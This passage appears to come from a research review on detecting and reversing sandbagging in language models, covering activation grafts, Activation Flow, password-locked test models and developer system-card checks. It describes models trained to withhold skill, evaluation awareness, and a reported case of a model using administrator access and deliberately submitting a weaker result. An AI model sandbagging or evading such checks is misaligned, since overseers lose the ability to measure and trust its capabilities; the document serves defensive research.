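| Two switches, each suppressing half the questions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

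Another possible explanation for the first row is that the suppression needs two switches on at once, so turning off either one restores the answer. Half-strength edits could show whether there is one switch or two, provided the threshold lies past the halfway point, as in the Qwen2.5-1.5B lock that Le and colleagues measured. At half strength, A or B alone should do little. Together they should cross the threshold if they move the same switch, but not if they move separate ones.

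A further test would reverse the edit by writing the held-back value into an honest run. If that direction controls the suppression, the model should start to sandbag in its usual way. Tan and colleagues' password-locked models allow a precise check because they were trained to sandbag by always giving the letter after the correct one. A successful reverse edit should produce that letter on nearly every question, while an edit that only damaged the model and left it guessing would produce it about a quarter of the time.

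Researchers would need to repeat these tests for each model and each kind of suppression. Le and colleagues found almost unrelated directions for prompted and fine-tuned sandbagging in the same base models.

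## Whether the edit can be found without an example of honest work

A graft takes its direction and target value from honest runs. An evaluator who receives a suspect model does not have the password that would produce such runs, and a model that always sandbags on the tasks that matter will not produce them either.

An evaluator who could make the model work honestly on the task itself would just read its answers and have no use for an edit. Niyigaba and colleagues make this point about passwords. A graft is therefore useful only if its honest runs can come from elsewhere, such as an easier task or a different prompt. Other methods need correct answers instead:

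| Method | Honest runs needed | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference graft | 2 to 5, paired with held-back runs | None |
| Switching off attention heads | Several hundred, or a stand-in | Some, to tune the settings |
| Activation Flow | None | About 40 |
| Fine-tuning | None | From one demonstration to several hundred |
| Noise injection | None | Enough to pick the best draw |
| Deep causal transcoding | None | 32, to pick the best vector |
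| Starting the model's reply | None | None |

### How few honest runs are enough

Le and colleagues normally compute the withholding direction from about 40 pairs of honest and held-back runs. To see how few pairs they needed, they recomputed the direction from smaller samples on a password-locked Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the grafted layers fixed.

| Pairs | Cosine similarity to the full direction | Recovery (% of gap) |
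|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 91 ± 19 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 97 ± 6 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 100 ± 6 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 101 ± 6 |

Simple averaging explains these similarities well. Suppose that each pair's difference is the true direction plus random variation from the question, and that the squared length of this variation is 0.38 times that of the true difference. Averaging *m* pairs divides the squared variation by *m*, so the cosine similarity should be about

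1 / √(1 + 0.38/*m*)

This gives 0.85, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98 for the four rows. The question-specific variation is small compared with the difference between honest and held-back work, so a few pairs remove most of that variation.

A model that sandbags inconsistently could supply such pairs by accident. In *Propensities Please*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 sandbagged on 43% of data-analysis questions when the prompt presented them as a dangerous-capability test. In many of the other cases, it doubted that the test was real and answered honestly. An evaluator could compare honest and held-back runs under the same prompt, although the resulting direction might partly represent doubt about the test. After the researchers trained the model on documents that supported the prompt's story, it sandbagged on 96% of questions and showed almost no doubt. Honest runs under that prompt were then rare, but the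 model still had no reason to hold back on the plain version of the questions.

### Borrowing the direction from an easier task

The honest runs could also come from a harmless task that the evaluator can grade. Le and colleagues tested this with four question sets: ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA, hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They trained password locks on two sets at a time, fitted the direction on one and applied the graft to the other. Average recovery on the other set was 91% to 98% for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A random direction recovered about 6%.

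Fitting and testing on the same set gave similar results, between 87% and 99%. The lowest average came from the 14-billion-parameter model, where the search for layers sometimes failed. Recovery on its five ARC-Easy locks was 8%, 10%, 67%, 98% and 101%, although all five had large gaps to close.

A direction found on school science questions can restore a sandbagging model's performance on hazardous biology questions, even though the two subjects require different knowledge. In these models, the direction represents whether the model is holding back, and the knowledge is already in the model. An evaluator could therefore collect honest runs on easy questions and apply the resulting direction to questions that are too dangerous or difficult to grade.

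However, each lock covered both subjects from the start. Training rewarded the same rule on both, and one internal signal is probably the easiest way to learn it. A model that learned to hold back on biology and on programming at different times might use two signals. When Le and colleagues transferred directions between separately trained models, recovery fell to between 48% and 76%.

Easy tasks are no help if the model sandbags only on hard ones, as Oak did in the auditing game. The evaluator then has honest runs on easy tasks and held-back runs on hard ones, and subtracting their averages mixes effort with subject matter. Suppose the first number in an activation represents the subject and the second represents effort. If the average is (5, 3) for honest work on easy questions and (1, −1) for held-back work on hard ones, the difference is

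(5, 3) − (1, −1) = (4, 4)

Half of the squared length of this difference comes from the subject. A graft along it would change both the model's effort and its representation of the question. If the model also held back on easy questions, with an average of (5, −1), the difference would be (0, 4), which contains only effort.

Research on other behaviour gives another reason not to assume that directions transfer between tasks. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes directions computed from models' own choices in two gambling games. Across four models, a direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. Those models were not sandbagging, but a direction that seems to represent "caution" or "effort" on one task may have little or no effect on another.

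### Borrowing the direction from another kind of sandbagging

As another shortcut, an evaluator can tell almost any model to answer badly, then tell it to answer well, and take the difference between its average activations in the two cases. If all sandbagging used the same internal signal, the resulting direction would also undo suppression that came from training.

Le and colleagues tested this on four models from three families. A direction from prompted sandbagging recovered about 0% of the gap in a fine-tuned lock. A direction from a fine-tuned lock recovered a little of the gap in prompted sandbagging, but inconsistently. When the direction came from the same sandbagging method it was applied to, it recovered 96% to 104% of the gap.

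The prompted and fine-tuned directions were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity was 0.06 to 0.13, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions. Directions from reinforcement learning were slightly closer to the fine-tuned ones, at 0.17 to 0.26.

An evaluator of an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether the model was made to sandbag, or by which method. A failed graft would not show that the model was already doing its best, because the direction might have come from the wrong source.

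### Starting the model's reply as a stand-in for honesty

Niyigaba and colleagues wanted to find the attention heads involved in a password lock without using the password. They used runs in which they had written the start of the model's reply, in place of honest runs. A model usually continues text consistently, so opening the reply with a promise of the correct answer can override a tendency to answer wrongly. This method requires neither training nor a set of correct answers.

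The stand-in was only partly honest. With it, the two password-locked Mistral models still answered about half of the questions wrong, though they may not have known some of the answers. Switching off the heads found with the stand-in then raised the base version's accuracy by about half a point and did not raise the instruction-tuned version's. The gains on the two circuit-broken models were no larger. Switching off these heads may add little because starting the reply already removes their effect.

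Reply-starting is also unreliable on prompted models. It changed MMLU accuracy as follows:

| Model | Before (%) | Reply started (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 27.8 |

On Mistral-24B, starting the model's reply for it seems to interfere with another method. Switching off selected heads gave 53.0% on its own but only 36.8% when the researchers combined the two.

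A partly honest stand-in might still be good enough for a graft, because a graft needs only a direction and a target value. Suppose starting the reply fully unlocks half of the runs and leaves the others unchanged. The average then moves halfway from the held-back activations to the honest ones, so the direction is right but the target is too low. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B lock that Le and colleagues measured, the coordinate was −28 when locked and +68 when honest, and accuracy rose at about +31. The stand-in would put the target at

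−28 + 0.5 × 96 = 20

which is below the threshold. The evaluator could set a higher target, or keep only the runs that ended in a correct answer, which requires an answer key. The added words would also leave their own trace in the activations. Comparing them with a neutral opening of the same length should cancel some of it.

### Computing a direction from correct answers

Le and colleagues also tried to build a direction without any honest runs. On ARC-Easy questions, they computed the change to a locked model's activations that raised the probability of the correct answer fastest. When they applied this direction to questions about hazardous knowledge, it recovered about 28% of the gap, whereas a direction from honest runs on ARC-Easy recovered close to 100%.

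The paper describes this method as label-free, but it requires knowing the correct answers to the easy questions. The 28% may also include a shift towards guessing. In a lock with 2% accuracy and an honest score of 80%, guessing alone would give *R* = 23/78, or about 0.29. The direction did beat random directions, so some of its effect was specific to it.

Tan and colleagues developed this idea much further in *Activation Flow*. They search in four stages for one vector that unlocks *k* questions with known answers.

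To set the target logits for each question, the researchers leave the wrong letters' logits unchanged and set the correct letter's logit to 5 above the highest of them. For example, if the locked model's logits for A to D are 2, 7, 1 and 3, and D is correct, the target for D is 12, so the required change is (0, 0, 0, 9).

The researchers add the same vector *x* to the activations of all *k* questions at one layer. They compute the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each logit would change if any one number in *x* rose slightly. For 40 questions in Qwen2.5-7B, this matrix has 160 rows and 3,584 columns.

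**Moving along the strongest directions.** A standard decomposition of the Jacobian gives pairs of directions, *v*ₐ in the activations and *u*ₐ in the logits, each with a strength σₐ. Moving the activations by one unit along *v*ₐ changes the logits by σₐ units along *u*ₐ. If *r* is the change still needed at a given step, the update is

*x* ← *x* + Σ (*r*·*u*ₐ / σₐ) *v*ₐ

The sum covers only the five strongest directions. A weak direction would need a large shift to produce a small effect. A change of one logit unit takes a shift of 0.1 when σₐ = 10 and a shift of 10 when σₐ = 0.1. Tan and colleagues also suspected that the weak directions mostly reflect details of the particular questions.

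The researchers move the targets gradually over 40 steps and recompute the Jacobian at each step, because a shift changes how later layers respond. The number of steps matters a great deal on some models. On a password-locked Qwen with 40 labelled questions, accuracy on new questions was 1% with one or eight steps and 93% with 40.

To turn the shift *x* into a graft, the researchers add it to the locked activations, which gives artificial "honest" activations. They use the average of these in place of the honest average to compute a direction and a target value, then apply an ordinary graft. They repeat this at every layer and keep the graft that produces the most correct answers on the labelled questions.

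### Results of Activation Flow

The table shows the six locked models' percentage accuracy on new ARC-Easy questions, averaged over several sets of labelled questions. The last two columns use the honest condition, for comparison.

| Model | Locked | *k* = 4 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 40 | Honest graft, 40 pairs | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4 | 73 | 92 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
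| Qwen2.5-7B, password | 0 | 32 | 61 | 93 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 14 | 83 | 91 | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B, password | 2 | 78 | 81 | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 6 | 54 | 60 | 69 | 75 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B, password | 2 | 31 | 46 | 72 | 2 | 91 |

At *k* = 40, the average over the six models was 85%, close to the 88% that fine-tuning reached on the same questions.

The results support the decision to drop the weak directions. A version that kept every direction hit its targets almost exactly and answered 92% of the labelled questions correctly, but only 61% of new ones. The version with five directions answered 84% of the labelled questions and 85% of new ones correctly. Fitting a separate shift to each question and averaging the shifts worked badly, scoring at most 27% on the two Qwen models. A shift fitted to one question tends to favour the letter of that question's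 labelled answer. On the password-locked Qwen, a typical shift led the model to choose that letter for 65 of 100 new questions.

With four labelled questions, Activation Flow beat fine-tuning on the password-locked Llama by 78% to 57% but lost on the password-locked Qwen by 32% to 77%, so it doesn't consistently need fewer labels than fine-tuning. Its advantage is a much smaller edit, with 3,584 numbers instead of 10.1 million for Qwen, at a single layer where researchers can study it.

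Activation Flow's scores also varied less than the honest graft's across five Qwen locks that differed only in random seed. At *k* = 40, Activation Flow scored between 82% and 96%, and the honest graft between 1% and 95%. An evaluator with honest runs might therefore want to try both.

The edits transferred reasonably well to OpenBookQA, where average accuracy reached 68%, compared with 73% for fine-tuning and 79% for the honest models. Both sets contain school science questions, so this transfer is much easier than one from school science to hazardous biology. Le and colleagues tried the harder transfer with a direction from a simple gradient. The results on step count suggest that a more careful search might have recovered more than 28%.

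### Whether there is a single "effort" direction

Le and colleagues found that the directions from prompted and trained sandbagging did not line up, and that a graft along either direction did not undo both kinds. This is evidence against models having a single direction for effort, because both kinds of sandbagging should then lower it.

Activation Flow supports the same conclusion, since its directions are nearly at right angles to the honest ones. When Tan and colleagues fitted it on two separate sets of 40 questions, the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.71 to 0.92, so the method is finding something consistently, even though it isn't what the password changes.

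The two kinds of direction also tend to work at different layers. On the eight locked models where a single honest graft succeeded at some layer, Activation Flow selected one of those layers in 103 of 240 fits, compared with 224 for the honest graft. Activation Flow never selected one for the password-locked Llama. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers listed the successful layers without having tested the honest graft at early layers.

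Activation Flow provides weaker evidence than failed transfer because it searches for any efficient way to raise the correct logits, so it could bypass a real effort direction. But when a direction from prompted sandbagging has no effect on a trained lock, the two kinds of suppression must differ, at least at the layers where the researchers grafted.

So probably no single "effort" vector will work on every suspect model. But any direction that makes a model give the answers it was withholding will work, provided the evaluator can recognize them as correct.

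### Problems that nobody can solve

The main weakness of Activation Flow is that it needs labels. The work people most want from a capable model includes problems whose answers nobody knows, so there are no labels for them. Taylor and colleagues note that their evaluations covered only tasks with clear correct answers.

One reply is to take the labels from easier problems, but this relies on the same transfer as a borrowed graft and fails in the same cases. If the model already answers the easy problems correctly, its logits need little or no change, and there is no suppression for the fitted shift to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one level of difficulty unlocked others, but their locks covered all the levels, including the one used for fine-tuning.

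An evaluator could also create hard problems with known answers. For example, someone could plant faults in the code before a security review and record where they are. This would work only if the model treated planted faults like real ones, since a strategic sandbagger that recognized the planted faults could report them and hide the rest.

Weaker supervisors could supply imperfect labels. Suppose 70% of the labels on four-option questions are correct and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong letters. Each wrong letter is then the label 10% of the time, 60 percentage points less often than the correct letter. Averaging over many questions could preserve much of the push toward correct answers. This would not work if the supervisor made the same mistakes as the sandbagging model, because the labels on those questions would match the answers the model already gives. That might happen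 with a lock that imitates a weak model. Ryd and colleagues overcame weak demonstrations by adding reinforcement learning, but Activation Flow has no second stage to correct errors learned from bad labels.

An automatic checker can replace labels for programs and formal proofs, but no such checker exists for research plans. With a checker, the evaluator can try many candidate edits, such as those from deep causal transcoding.

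Even when labels exist, written solutions can also involve too many targets for an exact fit. Tan and colleagues changed the logits of four letters at one position. If the evaluator instead sets one target for each token of a 400-token solution, nine solutions impose 3,600 conditions. The Qwen vector has only 3,584 numbers, so it generally could not meet them all exactly. The version with five directions does not aim for an exact fit, but nobody knows whether five are enough to keep a model working honestly through a whole program.

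### A test with the honest runs withheld

In all these experiments, the researchers knew how they had induced the sandbagging. A fairer test would divide the work between two teams. The first would train the models and keep the passwords and training methods secret. The second would receive the models, easy problems with answers, and hard problems without answers. The hard problems should require written programs or proofs, which a computer would score.

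Some models should hold back on both the easy and hard sets, some only on the hard set, and some on neither. In half of the models that hold back on both, the first team should train the two behaviours separately, so that the behaviours don't have to use the same signal. The second team would fit a graft to any honest runs it could get, run Activation Flow on the easy labels, and fine-tune on the same labels for comparison.

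If suppression has one source in each model, edits fitted on the easy problems should bring *R* close to 1 on the hard ones in models that hold back on both. If recovery is high only when the first team trained both behaviours together, the transfer that Le and colleagues found depends on how they built their locks. Testing the models that hold back only on hard problems would show whether any method works without labels for those problems. The second team should choose its final edit for each model before seeing any scores on the hard problems, because an evaluator with unsolved problems would have no scores to guide the choice.

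## Whether results on purpose-built test models carry over to models that choose to underperform

Le and colleagues recovered nearly all of the withheld performance in most of their models, but they had introduced the sandbagging themselves. They acknowledge that nobody has tested a graft on sandbagging that arose naturally. Sceptics think a graft might well fail in that case, because of how researchers make test models.

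A password gives a model two conditions, and training rewards it for treating them differently. Le and colleagues concede that this almost guarantees that a straight line through the activations will separate the two. A model that decides for itself to underperform may not have a single cue like this. It has to judge whether it is being tested, what a high score would lead to, and whether anyone would notice a low one. Its judgement could change from one question to the next. If it solved nine problems honestly and deliberately failed the tenth because it mentioned a pathogen, its average activations would mostly reflect honest work. It might also decide only partway through its reasoning, after the last token of the prompt, where Le and colleagues usually compute the direction.

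Test models can also be harder to catch than models that choose to underperform. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained the underperformance directly into its models, as a malicious developer might. Such a model never has to reason about holding back, so nobody can catch it by reading its reasoning. It may not even represent itself as sandbagging. Cedar, for example, had learned to imitate a weaker model. Taylor and colleagues think that a model that reasons about its strategy could be easier to detect, or harder if it adapts to resist detection. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals.

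### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Test models may also have unusually clean internal signals because researchers train them briefly on very uniform examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Training had given 20 of them false beliefs, 6 a habit of harmful advice, 6 a secret word to hide in a guessing game, and one a preference for cats.

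The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they calculated the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

They then added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, and its answers resembled the fine-tuning data. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking began a scientific-sounding guide to cakes. An AI agent that could see these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

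Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. All the training examples share a theme, so a constant shift towards that theme helps with each one. When the researchers removed the shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

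None of the 33 models was a sandbagger, and this trace is not the same thing as a withholding direction. The trace comes from comparing two models on the same text, whereas a withholding direction comes from comparing one model in two conditions. If fine-tuning adds a constant shift *b* in both conditions, the subtraction cancels it:

(honest + *b*) − (locked + *b*) = honest − locked

The finding supports the sceptics less directly, by suggesting that short, uniform training pushes a model towards crude solutions, such as moving every activation the same way. A graft is well suited to reversing a uniform movement. Consistent with this, *Routing Subspaces* reports that after Gemma-2-2B was fine-tuned to behave differently on tests, the average activations for the test and user framings were 5 to 10 times as far apart as in the original model. Behaviour learned over months of varied training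 might be less distinct in the activations.

Researchers could check this by training two password-locked models on the same questions and mixing plenty of unrelated text into the training data for one of them. If the graft recovered much less performance in that model, narrow training would partly explain the high recoveries so far.

### Models that only follow an instruction

Test models prompted to sandbag underperform because they are following instructions, so any method that makes a model worse at following instructions will appear to remove sandbagging.

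The researchers who trained gpt-oss-20b on pirate talk and on programs also put harmless instructions in the system prompt, such as saying the word "cat" three times, and counted how often the model complied. The training that restored its performance on olympiad mathematics also made it worse at following these instructions. The researchers would have preferred to use models with sandbagging trained into the weights, but even training on pirate talk stopped the ones they made from sandbagging.

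Activation edits need the same check. The usual control applies the edit to an honest run, in which the model is told to answer correctly. This control cannot detect whether the edit has stopped the model from following instructions, because a model that ignores the instruction will probably answer correctly anyway. An experimenter could add an unrelated instruction to the prompt and see whether the edited model still follows it.

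Some prompts give a model a reason to underperform without telling it to, which is closer to a choice. Tice and colleagues used noise to restore Mistral Large's full performance in a setting where it hadn't been told to sandbag. But the reason presumably still came from the prompt, and the noise could have obscured it. A model with its own motive to underperform would have that motive regardless of the prompt.

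### Less artificial test models

The best reply to the sceptics comes from the models that Le and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Their method has the model attempt each question several times, then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The model never saw a wrong answer letter to copy, and it could not rely on a fixed string because the researchers reworded the evaluation cue for the test.

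Grafts still recovered 95% to 101% of the gap on single answers in three model families. In the model the researchers examined most closely, the signal also resembled a password lock's. Its directions had an effective rank of about 7 over 23 layers, and the honest coordinate was about 25 rather than zero.

These results are about skill, since a model has to know the science to answer correctly. They show that a graft can do more than cancel a memorized password or an instruction to fail, but not that it can undo a strategy, because training rewarded the model directly for wrong answers and the model had nothing else to gain from them. The rule it learned still has only two conditions, evaluation and no evaluation. Grafts also mostly failed when Le and colleagues trained a model to sandbag in freely written answers.

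In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes about the kind of data a program handles, when it was being evaluated but not when it was deployed. They first trained it on documents describing this habit, to imitate how a model might pick it up naturally. They then added a steering vector computed from the model as it was before this training. This made the trained model write code as if it were deployed, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

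Building this vector did not require honest runs from the trained model, and an evaluator of a real sandbagger may not have such runs. But the model could write code with or without type hints, so the edit changed a habit rather than recovering a skill. Le and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare the work with their own.

*Routing Subspaces* covers both behaviour and skill. In *A Fine-Tuning-Installed Routing Subspace Controls Eval vs Deploy Behavior Across Model Families*, Konrad (2026) summarizes the experiments and reports that the edit narrowed the difference between test and ordinary behaviour in 11 of 12 cases. The manuscript reports ten, probably because the difference narrowed by only about one percentage point in one of the 11.

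Only four of the 12 cases measure skill. The other eight measure how often a model agrees with the user or complies with a request, and they include some of the most striking results. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the difference in compliance fell from 80 percentage points to 1, though the test had only 28 pairs of questions. The best evidence about skill comes from Gemma-2-2B, which the researchers fine-tuned five times with different random seeds. The edit reduced the average accuracy gap from 24 points to 2.4, and accuracy under the user framing barely changed on average.

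The same manuscript gives the sceptics some support. When the researchers copied attention outputs from the original Gemma-2-2B into the fine-tuned one, four neighbouring layers together recovered 94% of the sandbagging gap, but no single layer recovered much more than a third. Their short fine-tuning had put the behaviour into a narrow band of layers, and ordinary training might not do so. The manuscript describes released models with unknown training histories as a separate question.

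*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) studies political censorship in released chat models, a behavior that researchers did not create for testing. It finds that the censoring models mostly kept the knowledge and had learned a rule about when to express it. The Yi model recognized political topics internally but did not censor them. In the models tested, the direction for political sensitivity depended on each model's training.

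This suggests that ordinary commercial training, like a password lock, can leave knowledge intact while a learned rule blocks the model from stating it. An evaluator would have to find the direction separately for each model. But here the developers, rather than the model, chose what to withhold. They withheld political information, and stating a few facts is less demanding than writing out a hidden proof or program.

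### Sandbagging checks on frontier models

Developers have begun to look for sandbagging that nobody deliberately built into a model. Anthropic describes three such checks in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging.

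In the second check, Anthropic looked for scores that fell during training, which could happen if the model learned to sandbag partway through. Of about 200 tasks, eight showed a clear drop between an earlier version of the model and a later one. Refusals explained three of these drops. Two were on tasks where all versions did well and sometimes exploited the scoring, and one came from an oddity in how the model behaved in short contexts. Anthropic could not fully explain the other two but thought harmless variation was the likely cause.

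For the third check, Anthropic's researchers computed several vectors for evaluation awareness, two of them from Hua and colleagues' prompts, and subtracted each from the model's activations at every layer. They scaled each vector to about a tenth of the activations' typical length, roughly the strongest edit that did not noticeably garble the output. They also subtracted vectors for refusal. Neither kind of edit significantly changed the model's scores on two sets of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols and molecular cloning.

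The edits were strong enough to change the model's behaviour. Subtracting one of the awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and cooperate more with misuse, though the same edit uncovered no hidden skill in a different setting.

This is only weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was not sandbagging. Nguyen and colleagues used evaluation-related features to steer a known sandbagging model and uncovered the sandbagging only partially, so the method could miss sandbagging that nobody knows about. The edit also left the model with some awareness of being tested. In a blackmail test, the model almost stopped mentioning this awareness, but a tool that translates activations into words still found signs of it in a fairly large share of runs.

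Anthropic could strengthen the check by prompting a copy of the model to sandbag on the same biology questions and applying the same vectors. If the vectors restored the copy's score, their failure to raise the original model's score would be stronger evidence that the original wasn't sandbagging.

The closest thing to an unprompted case is in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic again had a model grade 1,000 transcripts, and this time researchers reviewed 20 that it had flagged. In one, Claude had to train a small model and submit its predictions. Claude used administrator access to find the true answers, then considered several submissions based on them. The best had almost no error, but Claude reasoned that submitting it might look like cheating and chose one with an error of 0.89 instead.

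Claude deliberately submitted a result worse than its best, but the task was scored only as pass or fail, and Claude expected either submission to pass. Anthropic does not regard this as a central example of sandbagging, because Claude was trying to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to seem less capable. It is also a poor test case for recovering skill, since the "full performance" would have been a more blatant cheat.

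Both transcript checks work only if the model reveals something in its text. Anthropic says in the Opus 4.6 card that subtle sandbagging could easily go undetected if the model never wrote about it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, say they suspect they are being tested more often than any other recent Claude. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may still do its best, so these remarks are not evidence of sandbagging.

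### Other reasons for a low score

The cases that Anthropic reviewed show that an edit can raise a model's score for several reasons other than the model secretly underperforming. For example, Opus 4.6 openly refused on three of its eight declining tasks, so an edit that reduced refusals would have raised those scores.

Honesty can also lower a score. In four of the flagged Mythos Preview transcripts, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it, and submitted a worse answer, sometimes scoring zero. An edit that weakened this restraint would raise the score by making the model cheat. In four others, the model kept to its original instructions while an automated program kept prompting it to optimize further. A higher score there could mean that it had stopped respecting the task's limits.

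Wording alone may sometimes lower a model's score. An independent researcher working with a small Gemma model found that presenting questions as an evaluation lowered accuracy in three of four subject areas, without any instruction to underperform. The model may have been sandbagging mildly, or the added text may have distracted it. If the text was a distraction, an edit that cancelled the text's effect would still raise the score.

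The cause of underperformance may even lie outside the model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes Anthropic's original plan for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026. If a classifier detected that someone was using the model to develop frontier AI, the system would secretly make the model's answers worse, using steering vectors among other methods. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after an angry reaction. When a request triggers the classifier, the system now openly switches the user to an older model.

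To an outside tester, secret steering of this kind would look much like sandbagging, even though the model had not chosen to underperform. Poor work alone is even weaker evidence of such a choice. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that some users accused Claude in November 2026 of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Anthropic disputes this, and the logs the users posted do not establish intent.

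False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose that one model in 50 sandbags, and that an edit clearly raises the score of 95% of sandbaggers and 20% of honest models. The chance that a model whose score rose was sandbagging is

0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 0.09

Taylor and colleagues ran into this problem when their blue team classified only two of the five suspect models correctly, even after it could train them. They recommend that developers train every model on examples of the task to remove any sandbagging, without first checking for it. But a researcher who wants to know whether an edit works on natural sandbagging first needs to establish that the model is sandbagging.

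### What a natural case would have to show

The decisive evidence would come from a model that started to underperform during ordinary training or use, when no one had rewarded or requested it. Researchers would first need to prove that the model had the skill, either by finding a correct solution in its private reasoning or by showing that it solved equally hard problems in a setting that gave it no apparent reason to underperform.

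Researchers would also need evidence that the model is underperforming strategically. One way to get it is to vary what the model believes about the consequences of its score. Background documents would indicate in one version of the test that a high score leads to restrictions, and in another that a low score does. A strategic model should do worse in the first version than in the second, while a model merely confused by test-like wording should do about equally badly in both.

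An edit would then have to make the model complete full tasks again, such as writing programs that pass hidden tests, on problems the researchers had not used to find the edit. It should also pass the usual controls with random edits and honest runs, and the edited model should still follow unrelated instructions and refuse to cheat. For comparison, the researchers would fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples.

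If a developer found an unexplained drop in a model's scores during training, the version from before the drop might supply the honest activations that a graft needs. Le and colleagues mention a reference model as a possible source of these activations. But training changes many things at once, so the two versions would differ in more than sandbagging. Comparing them on tasks where the score did not fall would help to separate sandbagging from the other changes.

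If a graft passed this test, the claim that grafts work only on artificial switches would be wrong for at least one kind of sandbagging. If fine-tuning restored performance and a graft fitted on good honest runs did not, that would be the first direct evidence for the claim. We would need several such cases, preferably from different developers, to learn which result is typical.
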